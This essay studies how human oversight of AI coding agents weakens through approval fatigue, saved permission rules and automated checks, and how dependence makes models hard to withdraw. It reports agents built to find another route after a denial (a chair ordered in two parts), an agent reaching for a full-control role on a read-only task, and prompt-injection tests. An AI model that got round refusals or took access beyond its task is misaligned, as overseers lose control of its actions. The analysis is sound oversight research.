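Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete files or expose a password and leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without a close look more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both see more incidents and have more requests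 to deal with, but a survey can't establish whether that is the reason.

Reading permission requests carefully doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the permission request lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run a short installation script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

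Refusing an agent's request may not stop it because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, developers design agents to look for another way when someone denies them permission. For example, if a manager rejects an AI assistant's order for an expensive chair, the assistant might order the same chair in two parts.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automated check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89%. Human testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. In the office, a check this good would let a bad order through about every 91 working days, compared with every 10 or 11 for a tired manager.

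The improvement could disappear if the office then used the assistant more. With ten times as many orders, a bad one would get through every nine days. The check is also a single piece of software, so an attacker who found a way past it could use the same method on every customer.

### What users do with experience

Users also loosen limits deliberately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

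Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent on 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it on about 9%. A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary.

That interpretation is reasonable, but an interruption isn't necessarily a safety measure. The most common reasons people gave for interrupting were to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%) and because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). An interruption also comes too late to stop an action that takes a second and can't be undone. The figures compare new users with those who stayed for hundreds of sessions, who may have liked autonomous agents from the start.

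The agents also worked longer without a person. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users were extending limits even though the models' abilities didn't require it. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because many new users joined.

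Some loosening of limits is hard to undo because users save it in their settings. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Some of these rules allowed any command, and others allowed whole programming languages, which has nearly the same effect. A user may write such a rule for one afternoon's work and then forget about it.

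### Tools added after release

Developers test a system with a particular set of tools, but customers can connect others after release. Suppose an office links its purchasing assistant to its email to read delivery notices, and later to its bank account to pay invoices. Each connection may be safe alone, but together they let anyone who can email the office try to get the assistant to pay a false invoice.

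Testing the tools one at a time would miss this danger, and testing them in combination soon becomes impractical as their number grows. Five tools form 10 pairs, but 20 form 190 pairs and more than a thousand groups of three.

The permissions a customer chooses can matter as much as the model. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, commissioned Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that agents read while working. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time when it had full access to the computer, and 6% of the time when an automated reviewer checked its actions. They almost never succeeded against Anthropic's latest models under either setting tested. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

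An agent can widen its own access while doing what someone asked. Anthropic describes an agent whose task was to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full control over the account, and an automated check blocked it. A hurried person might well have approved the role, since it would have let the agent finish the task.

The developer may not know what its customers have added. Anthropic says in its study of autonomy that it sees little of what customers build around its models and can't reliably group the separate requests it receives from a customer's software into sessions. About 80% of the actions it sampled seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. But another model made these judgments, and the company can learn little from them about how a particular customer's agent has changed over time.

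A developer could require a new test whenever a customer connects something as sensitive as a bank account. This would work only if the system ran on the developer's own servers and accepted no unapproved connections.

### Dependence and the return of GPT-4o

Each new user also raises the cost of stopping a system. For example, if a stop lasts 19 days and costs each customer $50 a day, the total is $950,000 with 1,000 customers and $950 million with a million. If an alarm points to a possible $10 billion disaster that the stop would prevent, the chance of disaster must be about 1 in 10,000 to justify stopping with 1,000 customers, and nearly 1 in 10 with a million.

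This assumes that the disaster would be equally bad however many customers the system has, which might be true if it helped someone make a weapon. If each customer adds to the harm, as with faulty financial advice, having more customers strengthens the case for stopping the system as well as increasing the losses from stopping it.

An interruption can also do more harm to each customer the longer they have used the system. In its first month with the assistant, the office still has people who know the suppliers and can order by phone. Two years later, they may have left or forgotten how. According to Anthropic, people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so a long interruption would already disrupt much of their work.

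Users can object strongly to losing a model, as OpenAI learned in 2025. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025). Within days, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

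*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, such as companionship. Other users had built their work around it, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found that a substantial share of posts were about users' rights, including whether a company should be free to withdraw a model that people rely on.

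Some of these users were resisting new limits as well as a new product. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattering people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave later models more safeguards to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationship that some users had formed with GPT-4o. Those users found the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive.

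OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that by then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models offered some of the warmth and creativity people had missed. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the model's popularity among those who could use it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

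OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says GPT-4o remained available to programmers even after it was retired from ChatGPT, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who were building their own versions through that access.

The protest delayed the withdrawal by about six months but didn't prevent it. OpenAI was replacing a product, not responding to an emergency, and it might not have delayed if GPT-4o had posed a serious danger. But the case shows that a company can reduce users' dependence on a system before withdrawing it, by giving notice and offering a substitute. In an emergency, it would have no time for either unless it had already prepared the substitute.

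### What would remain without rivals

Some of this pressure comes from competition between developers. Customers who cancelled ChatGPT could subscribe to another chatbot, and Anthropic has a reason to interrupt programmers less often if OpenAI interrupts them less often. Customers could not avoid a limit by switching if there were only one developer, or if every developer were bound by the same limit.

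Approval fatigue would remain, because the manager would spend the same 100 minutes a day on approvals no matter who made the assistant. She would also still want to connect it to her email.

Customers would also still compete with each other. Suppose every trading firm has to use the same AI system and have a person approve each trade. A firm whose staff approve trades without reading them will be faster than one whose staff read them, and will take business from the careful firm until that firm does the same. An agreement among developers doesn't remove this pressure unless it also binds the people who use their systems and someone checks that they comply.

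Dependence might even get worse with a single developer. When there are several systems and one has to stop, its customers can switch to another, at least for simple work, but customers of a sole system would all lose service at once. A single developer could ignore complaints more easily, but it would be responsible for more disruption when hospitals and payment systems stopped working.

Sytsma's model has one economy and no strategic competition, so the lost growth doesn't depend on rivals either. It is an absolute loss, and people might want to recover it even if nobody else were getting ahead.

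### Limits that grow stricter

What happens in use can also lead companies to tighten limits. OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's automated check is now designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Sometimes a company loosens some limits while tightening others. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised fewer unnecessary refusals for adults and said it had introduced software in most markets to identify users under 18.

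Many users want limits, as long as the limits don't waste their time. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. More than half of the answers called for clear bounds, ways to observe agents, or ways to reverse their actions. These developers would accept some limits in exchange for loosening others, so meeting their demand for safety doesn't always reduce what agents do.

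People also pay more attention when a request is worth reading. Claude Code's users reject 3% of its requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans it shows them. An office could therefore have the assistant present a few plans a day instead of 200 orders.

The purchasing assistant could also ask for approval only when an action can't be undone. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If the same were true of the assistant, the manager would get one or two requests a day and could spend ten minutes on each. But the assistant or its software would have to recognise irreversible actions correctly, and if it missed one, the manager wouldn't be asked about it.

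Legal liability gives customers another reason to keep a limit. Suppose the manager's time costs $36 an hour. Her approvals cost $60 a day, or $12,000 for each bad action she catches at the 5% rate. If a bad action costs the office $5,000, the office will save money by dropping the approvals. If the action also costs a supplier $50,000, the office will ignore that loss unless the law makes it pay. Courts have begun to hold companies liable for such losses. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

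Liability works less well for the largest disasters. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so beyond that point a greater danger doesn't give it any more reason to be careful.

Other industries have kept strict limits for decades, even where speed is valuable. High-frequency trading is one of Gwern's main examples of a business that can't wait for people. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares whose prices moved too far. The pauses have survived because they take effect without anyone's approval and apply to every firm at once.

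Aviation has limited what people do as well as what machines do. After a 1974 crash in North Carolina, investigators found that the pilots had been chatting about unrelated subjects during the approach. In 1981, the US regulator banned non-essential conversation and other distractions during critical stages of a flight. Yet airline pilots continue most of the landings they should abandon, so a strict rule can exist alongside lax practice in the same cockpit.

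The acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects, went on sale in the United States in 1982. Warnings and voluntary programmes failed to prevent pregnancies among patients. Since 2006, patients, doctors and pharmacies have had to register, and a pharmacy can't supply the drug to a patient who could become pregnant unless a recent pregnancy test was negative.

That limit grew stricter because doctors could recognise the harm and trace it to the drug, and because every legal sale went through a pharmacist who could refuse. AI agents meet these conditions only in part. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests as a pharmacist could, but nobody can do this once people can download the model. If a user approves a bad order without reading it, the loss may look like an ordinary mistake by the office.

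Medicine also offers an example of loosening a limit openly. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, and American pharmacies long had to see blood test results before supplying it. Some patients went without treatment because of the paperwork. In 2025, the regulator reviewed the evidence and dropped the requirement, although it still recommends the tests. If pharmacists had stopped looking at the results, nobody would have known when the limit ended or whether patients were safer with it.
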